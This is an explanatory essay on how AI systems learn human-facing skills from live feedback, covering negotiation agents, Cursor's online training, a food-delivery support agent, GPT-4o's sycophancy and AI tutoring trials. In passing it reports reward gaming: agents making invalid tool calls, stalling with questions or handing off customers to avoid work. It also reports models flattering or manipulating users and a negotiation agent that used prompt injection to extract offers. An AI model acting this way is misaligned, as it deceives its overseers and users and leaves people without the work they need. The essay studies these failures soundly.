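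On average, agents whose instructions emphasised warmth earned more points, created more value for both sides and left their counterparts more satisfied, mainly because they reached more deals. When they reached a deal involving several issues, they earned slightly less than cold agents. Dominant agents got better terms but failed to reach a deal more often, much like the stubborn bots of 2017. Different people wrote the instructions, so warm agents may also have differed in other ways.

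Warmth may not help an AI bargain with people as it did with other AIs, because each agent was in effect a simulated user for the other, and simulated users tend to be more cooperative than people. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the satisfaction ratings with human ones and found a correlation of 0.58, so AI ratings could account for about a third of the variation in people's ratings. That makes AI ratings informative, but a system that other AIs rate highly could still annoy people.

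One agent's designer used prompt injection as a shortcut, which means slipping an instruction into a message so that the model reading it obeys. The agent got its counterparts to reveal the offers they were prepared to make, then asked "how am I supposed to do that?" whenever they proposed anything worse. It was among the best agents at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. Walsh explains in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that prompt injection wouldn't work the same way on people, who would probably recognise the request as inappropriate.

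A person invented that tactic, but reinforcement learning against other AIs could find it too, since training rewards whatever works on the practice partner. Penalising departures from human play would help, because human negotiators seldom write such messages. Using practice partners that can resist the tactic would also help.

The opposite problem, that people have tricks of their own, is harder to spot in self-play. In a 2023 study by Johannes Schneider, Steffi Haag and Leona Chandra Kruse, more than 40 people haggled with a language model over a price, and some talked it into deals that went against its instructions. Current models are probably harder to fool in those ways, but people who gain from fooling a model will keep looking for new tricks. Developers will usually learn of these only after someone has tried them.

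## Learning from deployed systems' users

Companies that run popular AI systems already have more live interaction than any researcher could arrange. ChatGPT grew from one billion users to 1.2 billion in two months, according to an OpenAI manager quoted in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users. If people still write as often, 1.2 billion users send more than four billion messages a day. They may well send more, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first.

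This makes chatbots a good test of premise 3, which holds that live feedback comes at human speed however many conversations run in parallel.

### What a billion users can and can't speed up

The formula given with premise 3 multiplies the number of learning rounds by the sum of the feedback delay and the update time. Finding enough people for each round also takes time, and having more users shortens only this step.

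To compare two versions by their average scores, a common rule of thumb is that a developer needs

n ≈ 16σ²/δ² people for each version

where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and δ is the difference to detect. This is the salesperson's formula from earlier, adapted from yes-or-no outcomes to scores. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. Suppose donors rate a charity from 0 to 100 after a call, their ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a new opening raises the average by 1 point. Then n = 16 × 25² / 1² = 10,000, or 20,000 people for both versions. A fundraiser who makes twenty calls a day would need four years to reach them all.

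A chatbot with ChatGPT's 2025 traffic, 29,000 messages per second, could collect 20,000 usable conversation scores in just under two hours. This assumes that people send ten messages per conversation and that only one conversation in a thousand ends with a usable score, so the developer needs 20 million conversations, or 200 million messages.

The delay stays the same, though. A five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 rounds a year. If the outcome takes a year to appear, as with pupils' progress in school, there is time for only one round.

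If the results from each version took a year to arrive, a developer could still release a new version every week, and after the first year results would also arrive weekly. But each new version could draw only on what people had done with versions at least a year old, so a series of improvements that each depend on the results of the last would advance by only one step a year.

Testing many versions at once also can't replace rounds of testing that build on earlier results. Suppose a developer can perfectly measure 100 variations of a fundraising pitch. If their quality follows a bell curve, the best will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the developer instead tests ten at a time and bases each new batch on the previous winner, each round gains about 1.54 standard deviations, and ten rounds gain about 15. This assumes that later variations differ as much as the first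 ones did, which they probably wouldn't. Still, testing 1,000 variations at once would raise the single-round gain only from 2.5 to 3.2. The benefit of a large sample is that it can keep noise from wasting a round.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published an unusually detailed account of learning quickly from users. Programming isn't mainly a human-facing skill, because a computer can check whether code runs. But whether a programmer welcomes a suggestion depends on what they are trying to do at that moment.

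The company began with Tab, a feature that predicts the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

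0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it is worth making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but had to reject far fewer.

Cursor's training method needs on-policy data, because its estimate of how to improve a model is correct only for that model's own suggestions. Cursor therefore had to release each new version to users before it could calculate the next update. Each round took between an hour and a half and two hours.

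Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that writes and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor records how users respond to the current version, collecting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from their interactions. It converts the responses into rewards and uses them to adjust the model's weights. It then tests the new version to check that nothing important has got worse, and releases it if the results are good. Each cycle takes about five hours.

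In randomised comparisons, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Detecting changes this small requires many users. If one message in ten originally led to a dissatisfied reply, a developer would need about 142,000 messages for each version to detect a 3.13% fall reliably. A human worker who handled twenty messages each working day would take 57 years to collect enough for both versions.

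Composer had already trained in simulated coding environments, which Jackson's team consider very effective. They turned to real users because they find a computer much easier to simulate than the person using it, and simulated users always introduce some error. This fits the milder claim that only the last part of a skill needs live interaction. But they didn't compare real users with simulated ones at equal cost, so it is unclear how much of the gain required real people.

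Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so waiting for people probably takes up only part of the five hours. Faster computers could shorten the rest. The wait for feedback may grow as agents improve, because users will leave them to work alone for longer. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, since the user will judge a finished job instead of a single edit. If each job took two days, even instant updates would allow no more than about 180 rounds of feedback a year.

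Composer also learned two ways to get better rewards without helping anyone. One involved tool calls, which are structured requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

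The second case was harder to distinguish from good behavior. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is often right, but Composer would have kept editing less and less if Cursor hadn't changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such gaming is a greater risk with live users but also easier to catch, because people who want their work done will notice when it isn't. However, Cursor caught the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring the model's behavior. A user who gets a sensible-sounding question may not realize that the agent is avoiding the work.

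### A customer-service agent that learned from its mistakes

Customer service is closer to a human-facing skill, because the agent often has to calm someone down, find out what happened and get them to accept a solution. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was answering Keeta's customers in seven countries and territories, and Keeta wanted to replace it with a cheaper model of its own.

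The company first trained an open model on records of past customer-service conversations, most of them handled by GPT-5.4. This raised the share of simulated cases the model completed from 79.0% to 93.0%, but the model also made more confirmed mistakes, such as telling a customer that it had contacted the courier when it hadn't. These "bad cases" appeared in 6.42% of its simulated conversations, compared with 5.59% before the training and 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Jiang's team concluded that imitation had taught the model the procedures but not how to avoid errors that arise only when it acts on its own. This is the distribution shift that theorists of imitation learning predict.

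The new model then began serving some of Keeta's real customers, while GPT-5.4 served the rest. In each round, a more capable model from outside the company inspected the new model's conversations around the clock. A separate review challenged each suspected mistake before anyone treated it as real. The inspecting model also judged whether the fault lay with the new model or with a faulty tool or badly written policy, which staff could repair.

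If the agent was at fault, the outside model cut the conversation off at the first wrong decision and wrote a correction, using only information available to the agent at the time. The agent then answered again from that point. A frozen copy of the agent, given the diagnosis and the correction, estimated the probability of each possible next word, and training moved the agent's own probabilities towards those estimates. Keeta tested the trained agent in simulation and compared it with GPT-5.4 on real customers, and a person approved each release.

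| Version | Period of service in 2026 | Bad cases in simulation | Satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 30 July–11 August | 6.42% | −4.6 |
| After round 1 | 11–18 August | 4.35% | −8.0 |
| After round 2 | 18–27 August | 4.72% | −4.9 |
| After round 3 | 27 August–4 September | 4.47% | −3.1 |
| After round 4 | 10–24 September | 4.11% | +0.3 |
| After round 5 | 5–15 October | 1.97% | +1.7 |

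The bad-case rates come from 559 simulated conversations, so the number of bad conversations fell from about 36 to 11, mostly in the first and last rounds. Satisfaction is the share of real customers' ratings that were four or five stars. Neither of the last two differences is statistically significant, so the new model had caught up with GPT-5.4 but wasn't clearly better.

Customers supplied only the situations, including those the agent's own mistakes had created. The outside model identified the mistakes and wrote the corrections. The method closely resembles DAgger, in which a learner acts and an expert says what it should have done. The final round needed only 280 corrections.

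Keeta chose not to use customer satisfaction as a reward. Jiang and colleagues explain that most customers never give a rating, and those who do give it only at the end, so the rating doesn't show which remark was at fault. Customers can also give a polite agent one star because the courier was late or the food was cold.

Simulated customers might also have supplied the situations. Jiang and colleagues say the remaining errors emerge only in deployment, but they didn't train a version on simulated mistakes to check. They also haven't measured how closely their simulated customers resemble real ones.

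Five rounds took eleven weeks, much longer than the conversations themselves. Inspecting, correcting, testing and approving each version probably took most of that time. Finding out whether customers were happier could have taken far longer. If the final version's lead of 1.7 points was real, confirming it would have required about 15 times as many ratings, which would have taken about five months to collect at the rate they were arriving. A service with few ratings can therefore get quick feedback from each customer but still learn slowly about small improvements.

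Like Composer, one of Keeta's experimental models learned to avoid mistakes by avoiding the work. Jiang and colleagues trained it on the same corrections, simply teaching it to prefer each one to the original mistake. It started transferring customers to human staff at the start of the conversation. Its bad-case rate was 1.88%, slightly lower than the released version's, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

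### What quick approval teaches

Even when people's reactions are plentiful and immediate, developers have to choose which ones to reward. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, tested three choices of reward on a small talking robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. The robot had six speaking styles: it could speak slowly, normally or fast, and either briefly or in detail. Over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters, it adjusted how it selected a style after every conversation.

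The robot chose its style by Thompson sampling. It counted each style's successes, s, and failures, f. Before each conversation, it drew a random number for each style from a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, which centres near the style's success rate so far and narrows as evidence builds up. It then used the style with the highest number. The robot therefore often chose styles that had done well, but still occasionally tried those with little evidence.

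A conversation counted as a success in one condition if the visitor rated it at least 6 out of 7, in another if it ended with thanks or a goodbye, and in the third if it lasted at least two exchanges. The robot came to prefer different styles under the three definitions, though all three seem like reasonable signs of a good conversation. Song and colleagues couldn't fairly compare the learned styles with random choice, because they collected most of the random-choice data on holidays and the other data mostly on weekdays. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of reward matters, but not how much the learning helped.

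OpenAI had a more serious version of this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

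OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the new version's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and started restoring the old version on Monday.

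A larger trial with the same measurements probably wouldn't have helped, because more ratings don't correct for people's tendency to approve of answers that agree with them. Running more rounds makes that bias worse, because each one can push the model further towards flattery.

Training for approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human preferences, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers. The training made people 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer on difficult reading questions, and 18 points more likely on programming problems. People approved of these answers because they hadn't noticed the mistakes, so asking more people for an equally quick opinion wouldn't have exposed them.

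In the same year, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the models learned to manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Real people may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones. But if a deployed model did behave this way, its average ratings would hardly show it.

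The obvious remedy is to reward outcomes that matter more, but these usually take longer to observe. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A model that learned only from users' satisfaction three months later could complete at most four rounds of learning a year.

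Developers can compromise by training on a quick proxy and periodically checking it against the slow outcome. With a five-hour training cycle and checks every three months, a model would go through nearly 440 rounds between checks. The proxy would have to stay reliable throughout, and GPT-4o went wrong in a single update. Premise 3 is therefore stronger than Cursor's speed suggests. Feedback can arrive within hours, but developers may still have to wait for slower feedback if the quick feedback rewards the wrong behavior.

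People can notice some long-term harms early if someone asks the right question. Once everyone had access to GPT-4o, OpenAI took about two days to discover that the model had started flattering users, and its expert testers had come close to noticing before the release. The company said it would test specifically for flattery before future releases. Developers can check for a known failure like this without waiting for its long-term effects, but they may still have to release a model to discover the next one.

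### Conversations that developers may not use

Developers can't train on every conversation users have with their systems. By default, OpenAI trains on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts but not business accounts, and personal users can opt out. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking personal users of its Claude models whether it could train on their chats. The change did not apply to business customers.

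This exclusion matters more for some human-facing skills than for others. In 2025 Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that people mostly used ChatGPT for practical guidance, information and writing. Such chats can teach a model to explain things clearly or ask good questions. Sales calls, contract negotiations and meetings between managers and staff are much more likely to involve business accounts. A personal user may ask for help with a difficult negotiation, but the chatbot usually doesn't see what the other side says or how the negotiation ends.

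Keeta avoided much of this difficulty by training its own model on records from its own customers. Even so, Jiang and colleagues say that using such records requires explicit authorisation, removal of identifying details, restricted access and a log of who has viewed which records. An AI company that supplies sales agents to a thousand firms would need permission from each of them to combine their calls. Without that permission, the agent at each firm would have to learn mostly from that firm's customers. A firm that makes 2,000 sales calls a month would need ten months to compare two versions of its agent with 10,000 calls each, even if every customer decided during the call.

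The other person in the conversation also has rights. A donor who answers a call from an AI fundraiser hasn't accepted the AI company's terms of service. Some places, including California, require everyone on a confidential call to agree before anyone records it. That rule doesn't apply to text messages, but they can still contain personal information that privacy law protects.

People may also object to being practised on, even if nobody misuses their data. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive AI-written comments were by secretly posting more than a thousand of them on a Reddit forum where members invite others to change their minds. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project, but the forum's moderators objected publicly when they found out. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish their results.

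A developer can instead recruit volunteers, as most of the persuasion researchers did. But volunteers have already agreed to talk, so a system can't learn from them how to deal with people who would rather hang up. It has to learn that from such people in ordinary use, where the developer needs their permission and a reason for them to stay on the line.

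## Teaching and the delay before learning shows

Premise 3 looks strongest for teaching. A lesson succeeds if the student can later do something without help, and a developer has to wait to find that out. If an AI tutor talks to a million students in a day, its developer can know by evening how many enjoyed it and how many answered correctly, but may not know what they learned until the summer exams.

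### Why good practice can teach little

Psychologists distinguish how well students perform during practice from how much they learn. One test of learning is retention, whether students can still do the task after a delay. Another is transfer, whether they can apply what they learned to an unfamiliar problem.

Students can do better during practice but learn less. In a small experiment published in 2007, Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor taught college students to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids. Students who practised one kind of solid at a time got 89% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% for students who practised all four mixed together. On a test a week later, the first group got 20% right and the mixed group 63%. Students in the mixed group had to work out which formula to use for each practice problem, as they did on the test.

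The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow students down during practice but help them remember. Spreading practice over several days is one example. An AI tutor trained with rewards for students' correct answers during the session would tend to remove these difficulties.

Students' opinions can mislead a developer as well. In 2019 Louis Deslauriers and colleagues reported that physics students at Harvard felt they had learned more from polished lectures than from classes where they worked on problems themselves, but they scored higher on tests after the problem-solving classes.

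### Practising maths with GPT-4

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found a similar reversal with AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised maths in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. Some classes had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some had a version that gave hints but not answers, and some had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without help. The percentages below come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, and the standard deviations come from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026).

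| Help during practice | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Exam result, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% more | 17% lower (−0.19 standard deviations) |
| Version that gave hints | 127% more | About the same (−0.01 standard deviations) |

The two chatbots ranked in the same order on practice scores as on exam scores. But students using either chatbot scored far higher in practice than students without AI, who did at least as well on the exam. Bastani and colleagues think students used ordinary GPT-4 as a crutch. Those students didn't notice they had learned less.

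In other experiments, learning and the quick signals did not change together. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, but course ratings and measures of engagement didn't detectably change. CBS News' *Students who used AI were happier in class, UMass study finds* describes two economics classes in which the students allowed to use AI were happier and more engaged but scored no better.

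The quality of students' work can also be a misleading measure of how much they have learned. Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI hardly changed students' essays at first. A week later, when students wrote without AI, those who had used it earlier wrote better. These gains were larger among students who had asked the AI to explain ideas than among those who had used it to generate text.

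### What three trials told the developers

Three large trials reported in 2026 show how late and noisy a developer's feedback on learning can be. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* covers schools in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* covers the use of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in remedial maths in Tennessee. Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* covers a study assistant at the University of Maryland.

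| Trial | Length | Comparison | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 12 schools | Eight weeks of lessons | Ordinary maths lessons | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, 18 schools | Two years | Usual remedial maths, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Maryland, 30 instructors | One semester | Teaching without the assistant | −0.37 among sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |

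The trials differed in much more than which tutor they used. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned lessons around Gemini, students worked with it in pairs, and the class discussed the results. Students used it for about 15 hours on average. In Tennessee, Khanmigo appeared alongside the exercises, and students could ignore it. In Maryland, the assistant was optional, and few students used it.

The effect in Sierra Leone is about the same as moving a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Lessons began on 6 October 2025, and data collection finished on 10 December, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of trials. The technical report is dated May 2026. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the trial, so the result can't be attributed to either model alone.

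Google had 113,344 messages from these lessons, but it couldn't match them to individual test scores because students shared devices. Google and Fab AI could see that about three-quarters of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions, but not whether the questions helped. They also couldn't separate Gemini's effect from the effects of the teachers' planning or the work in pairs. The final test came straight after the lessons, so it doesn't show what students remembered a year later.

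The result was also too imprecise to guide small improvements. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49, which implies a standard error of about 0.12. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two versions of the tutor, Google would need a standard error of about 0.018 (0.05 / 2.8). That would take about 43 times as many classes, or more than 2,000.

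In Tennessee, the most useful feedback for the developer came from usage records. The typical student messaged Khanmigo on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Students' gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI, so Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains probably came from the practice itself.

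Khan Academy discovered this without waiting for two years of test scores. In January 2026, seven months before the results came out, it made the tutor open by default, and it later redesigned the tutor to start automatically during practice because students weren't seeking help. But the company couldn't tell from usage records whether more conversation would raise scores. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, its founder, Sal Khan, emphasises a larger estimate from the trial, 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. That estimate covers the whole programme, including the ordinary exercises, so it doesn't isolate the effect of more conversation either.

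Low use is common. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme that students were supposed to use for an hour a week. They averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

The Maryland result is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant drew students away from existing course activities, since recorded participation fell by 0.90 standard deviations. But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the whole loss of 0.29 standard deviations fell on the students who used it, each would have lost on average

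0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

which would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. A few conversations with a chatbot are unlikely to do that. With only 15 instructors in each group, chance differences in their courses or grading could explain some of the result.

A developer couldn't conclude from Maryland that AI tutoring harms students, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students rather than answer directly. The developer could learn within weeks that hardly anyone wanted the product in this form, and that fewer than 1% of requests were for feedback on the student's own work.

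Even after a clear success, a developer may not know what to build next. Instructors in Li and colleagues' trial created 33 types of AI activity, from practice exams to role-play with simulated clients, and most courses combined several. The trial was too small to show which ones worked.

### Testing sooner

The simplest way to shorten the delay is to test students right after a session, without help. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study, in this way. Each person took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test with new questions. The AI tutors were general-purpose language models with brief instructions. On average, they raised scores about six percentage points more than the videos did, and their results were statistically equivalent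 to the human tutors'.

This is evidence against premise 2 for the basics of tutoring, because the researchers didn't train the models on students' later results. However, no group practised alone, so some of the gain may have come from doing problems rather than from the conversation. The researchers established equivalence for the exam as a whole and for maths, but couldn't establish it for the verbal section.

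The experiment tested 13 AI tutors at once and took two months. Even so, it was better at showing that AI tutoring works than at choosing between tutors. The figures in the paper imply that students' gains had a standard deviation of about 16.4 points. With roughly 160 sessions per tutor, the smallest difference it could reliably detect between two tutors was about

4 × 16.4 / √160 ≈ 5.2 points

or nearly as much as the whole benefit of tutoring. Adjusting for students' starting scores would reduce this somewhat. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 4,300 sessions per tutor.

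Including more students would solve that problem, but not the problem of forgetting. An immediate test in Rohrer and Taylor's experiment might have favoured the students who practised one solid at a time. Northcutt and colleagues didn't measure retention, partly because AI is improving so quickly that the tutors could be obsolete before the results came out.

Signs of mastery during practice have a similar weakness. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested practice that encouraged students to get three answers right in a row. More students did so, but this alone didn't improve their results on a delayed test. Adding an AI tutor gave more promising delayed results, but they were only marginally significant.

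Another fast design switches each student between tutors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi randomly assigned a human or an AI to each tutoring session in British schools, with a human tutor checking the AI's messages before students saw them. Students did at least as well with the AI. But because the same students had both kinds of session, the researchers couldn't attribute later results to either one, and they say that measuring longer-term effects will require a different approach.

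### Predicting the later result

A developer can also estimate the later result from several quick measures at once. In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a way to do this called the surrogate index. It uses records of past students for whom both the quick measures and the later result are known:

index for a student = average later result of past students with the same quick measures and background

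estimated effect of a new tutor = average index with the new tutor − average index with the old one

Suppose past students who solved five of ten practice problems averaged 60 on the summer exam, and those who solved seven averaged 68. If a new tutor raises the average student from five problems to seven, the index predicts a gain of eight points on the exam, months before the students take it.

The prediction is correct only if students with the same quick measures have the same expected exam result, whichever tutor they had, and the relationship in the old records still holds for the new students. The first condition failed for ordinary GPT-4 in Turkey. It raised practice scores while reducing the work students did for themselves, so seven correct answers with GPT-4 reflected less knowledge than seven without it.

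Confounding can also distort old records. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) gives an example from Goblins, an AI maths tutor in Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. But nobody assigned them to practise more, so the difference may reflect their motivation.

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California. They could estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years using employment in the first year and a half. The early and later measures were both of employment, which probably helped. For a tutor, the closest equivalent would be to predict unaided exam results from unaided quizzes a few weeks after each lesson, rather than from practice scores or satisfaction.

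Even an official exam can be a poor measure of lasting learning. At the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random, Scott Carrell and James West found in 2010 that students whose professors got the best results in introductory calculus tended to do worse in later, related courses. Students also gave higher ratings to professors who raised their current grades. A developer who relied on end-of-term exams could likewise reward teaching that leads to worse results later, and would have no reason to suspect it until the following year.

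### Modelling what a student knows

Knowledge tracing estimates what a student knows from their answers. In the version that Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s, a student either has or hasn't learned each skill. Let P be the estimated probability that the student has learned it, s the chance of getting a problem wrong by a slip, and g the chance of getting it right without knowing the skill. After a correct answer, the new estimate is

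P(learned, given a correct answer) = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

If P is 0.4, s is 0.1 and g is 0.2, one correct answer raises the estimate to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The model then adds a little for what the student may have learned by working on the problem. A developer can use such a model as a simulated student and try thousands of lesson plans on it in seconds.

AI help makes the estimate less reliable. If students who haven't learned the skill answer correctly 90% of the time with a chatbot's help, g is 0.9 and the same answer leaves P at 0.4. A model that still sets g at 0.2 will record skills the student doesn't have. The standard version also treats students as never forgetting, so a lesson plan that looks best in the model may be poor for retention.

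In 2017 Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill reported that such a model had wrongly predicted that an adaptive plan for teaching fractions would do much better than a standard one. Real students did about equally well with both. They recommended testing each plan on several student models first, since a plan that does well in only one may do so because of that model's errors.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a richer model in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They were teaching students to program in Python, where first attempts nearly always contain an error, so under standard knowledge tracing no student would have counted as having mastered anything. Their model describes each student by a starting level, a learning speed and the highest level the student could reach in that part of the course. A language model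 estimates how many serious attempts the student made and how productively they used the chatbot.

The system keeps many possible descriptions of the student and gives more weight to those that match the student's behaviour. It simulates different sequences of problems, picks the one that should teach the most, and assigns the first problem in that sequence. After the student works on that problem, the system updates its descriptions and plans again. The researchers had set the model's parameters with data from a pilot study in summer 2024.

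A trial of the system ran in ten high schools in Taipei from January to June 2025. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot, but the system chose the problems for half of them, while the other half followed a fixed order from easy to hard. Among 770 students, the first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without digital devices. The difference was about 0.22 for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the first group spent more time on them.

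A tutor can therefore improve by practising mostly on a model of students, with one small pilot to calibrate the model. Chung and colleagues still needed five months to find out that this had worked, and their exam didn't test what students remembered a year later. Their system chose only the difficulty of each problem, which is much easier to simulate than a student's reaction to an explanation.

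### Training tutors on simulated students and rubrics

Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train a tutor over whole conversations. Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, argue that the usual approach of rewarding each reply by people's immediate preferences works badly for tutoring. A preferred reply might simply give the answer. Their tutor summarises the conversation as an estimate of the student's state, then chooses what kind of action to take next, such as asking a question, based on its expected effect on the rest of the conversation.

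In 2025 David Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded an AI tutor when a simulated student could solve the problem after their conversation, and penalised it when judging models flagged it for giving away the answer or teaching badly. The same year, Alexander Scarlatos and colleagues scored possible tutor replies using a student model to predict whether the student would answer the next question correctly, and another language model to mark each reply against a rubric of good tutoring practices.

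All three methods improved simulated students' results or automatic scores, but none of the papers measured what real students learned. The simulated students also had no long-term memory to test. A language model playing a student seems to learn an explanation because the explanation is still in the conversation. It doesn't forget the explanation after a few days, so a tutor can't learn from it which explanations real students will remember.

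Rubrics avoid the need to simulate memory, but students may not learn more from a tutor that scores well on them. In *StudentBench*, expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and the researchers checked the conversations for six teaching behaviours, such as asking students to explain. Some models that did poorly by these standards still produced learning gains equal to those of human tutors. In maths sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages from students, more correct practice and larger gains, but the researchers didn't randomise reply speed.

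A sensible rule may also be wrong for particular students. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some university students an AI tutor from the start and made others read on their own first. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations overall. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first, so a rubric that rewarded making students try alone would have given the worse design a higher score.

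Google's LearnLM was trained partly on people's judgements of how well it taught, and the British trial then tested it with pupils, so it is a partial exception to the lack of tests on real learners. But the trial compared LearnLM with human tutors, not with the same model without that training, so it doesn't show whether the judgements improved its teaching.

### Ten design choices

Suppose a developer has ten decisions to make about a tutor, such as whether it should open automatically, mix topics or let students ask for the answer. Each decision has two options, and what matters is an unaided test one term after the teaching ends. Testing a decision then takes two terms. If the developer makes the decisions one at a time, with three terms a year, the total is

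10 × 2 = 20 terms, or nearly seven years

The developer can instead test all ten decisions together by tossing a coin for each one, separately for every student. The developer doesn't need to compare all 1,024 possible tutors. About half the students will have a tutor that opens automatically, and the other nine features will be about equally common among students with and without it. The developer can therefore answer all ten questions in two terms with the same students.

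This also needs fewer students. By the rule of thumb for comparing two averages, detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations takes 16 / 0.05² = 6,400 students per option, or 12,800 in all. Ten separate tests would need 128,000. If teachers have to use one version for a whole class, both numbers will be much larger, because students in the same class tend to have similar results.

Testing in parallel has drawbacks. Even if none of the ten decisions mattered, there would be a 40% chance that at least one seemed to, so the developer needs a stricter standard of evidence and somewhat more students. The effect of one decision may also depend on another. For example, withholding answers might help only if the tutor opens automatically. Measuring how one decision changes another's effect takes four times as many students as measuring the individual effects with the same precision.

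As with chatbots, tests can't run in parallel when each idea depends on the results of the last, so testing ten such ideas would still take nearly seven years. The underlying language model would probably change many times in that period, and some of the early results might no longer apply.

Published research can reduce how much an AI tutor needs to learn from interacting with students. For example, the tutor can learn from text that mixed practice helps people remember, because Rohrer and Taylor have already tested students after a week's delay. There is much less research on questions that arise only with AI tutors, such as whether students will keep talking to one that never gives them the answer.

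## Sales, management and running a business

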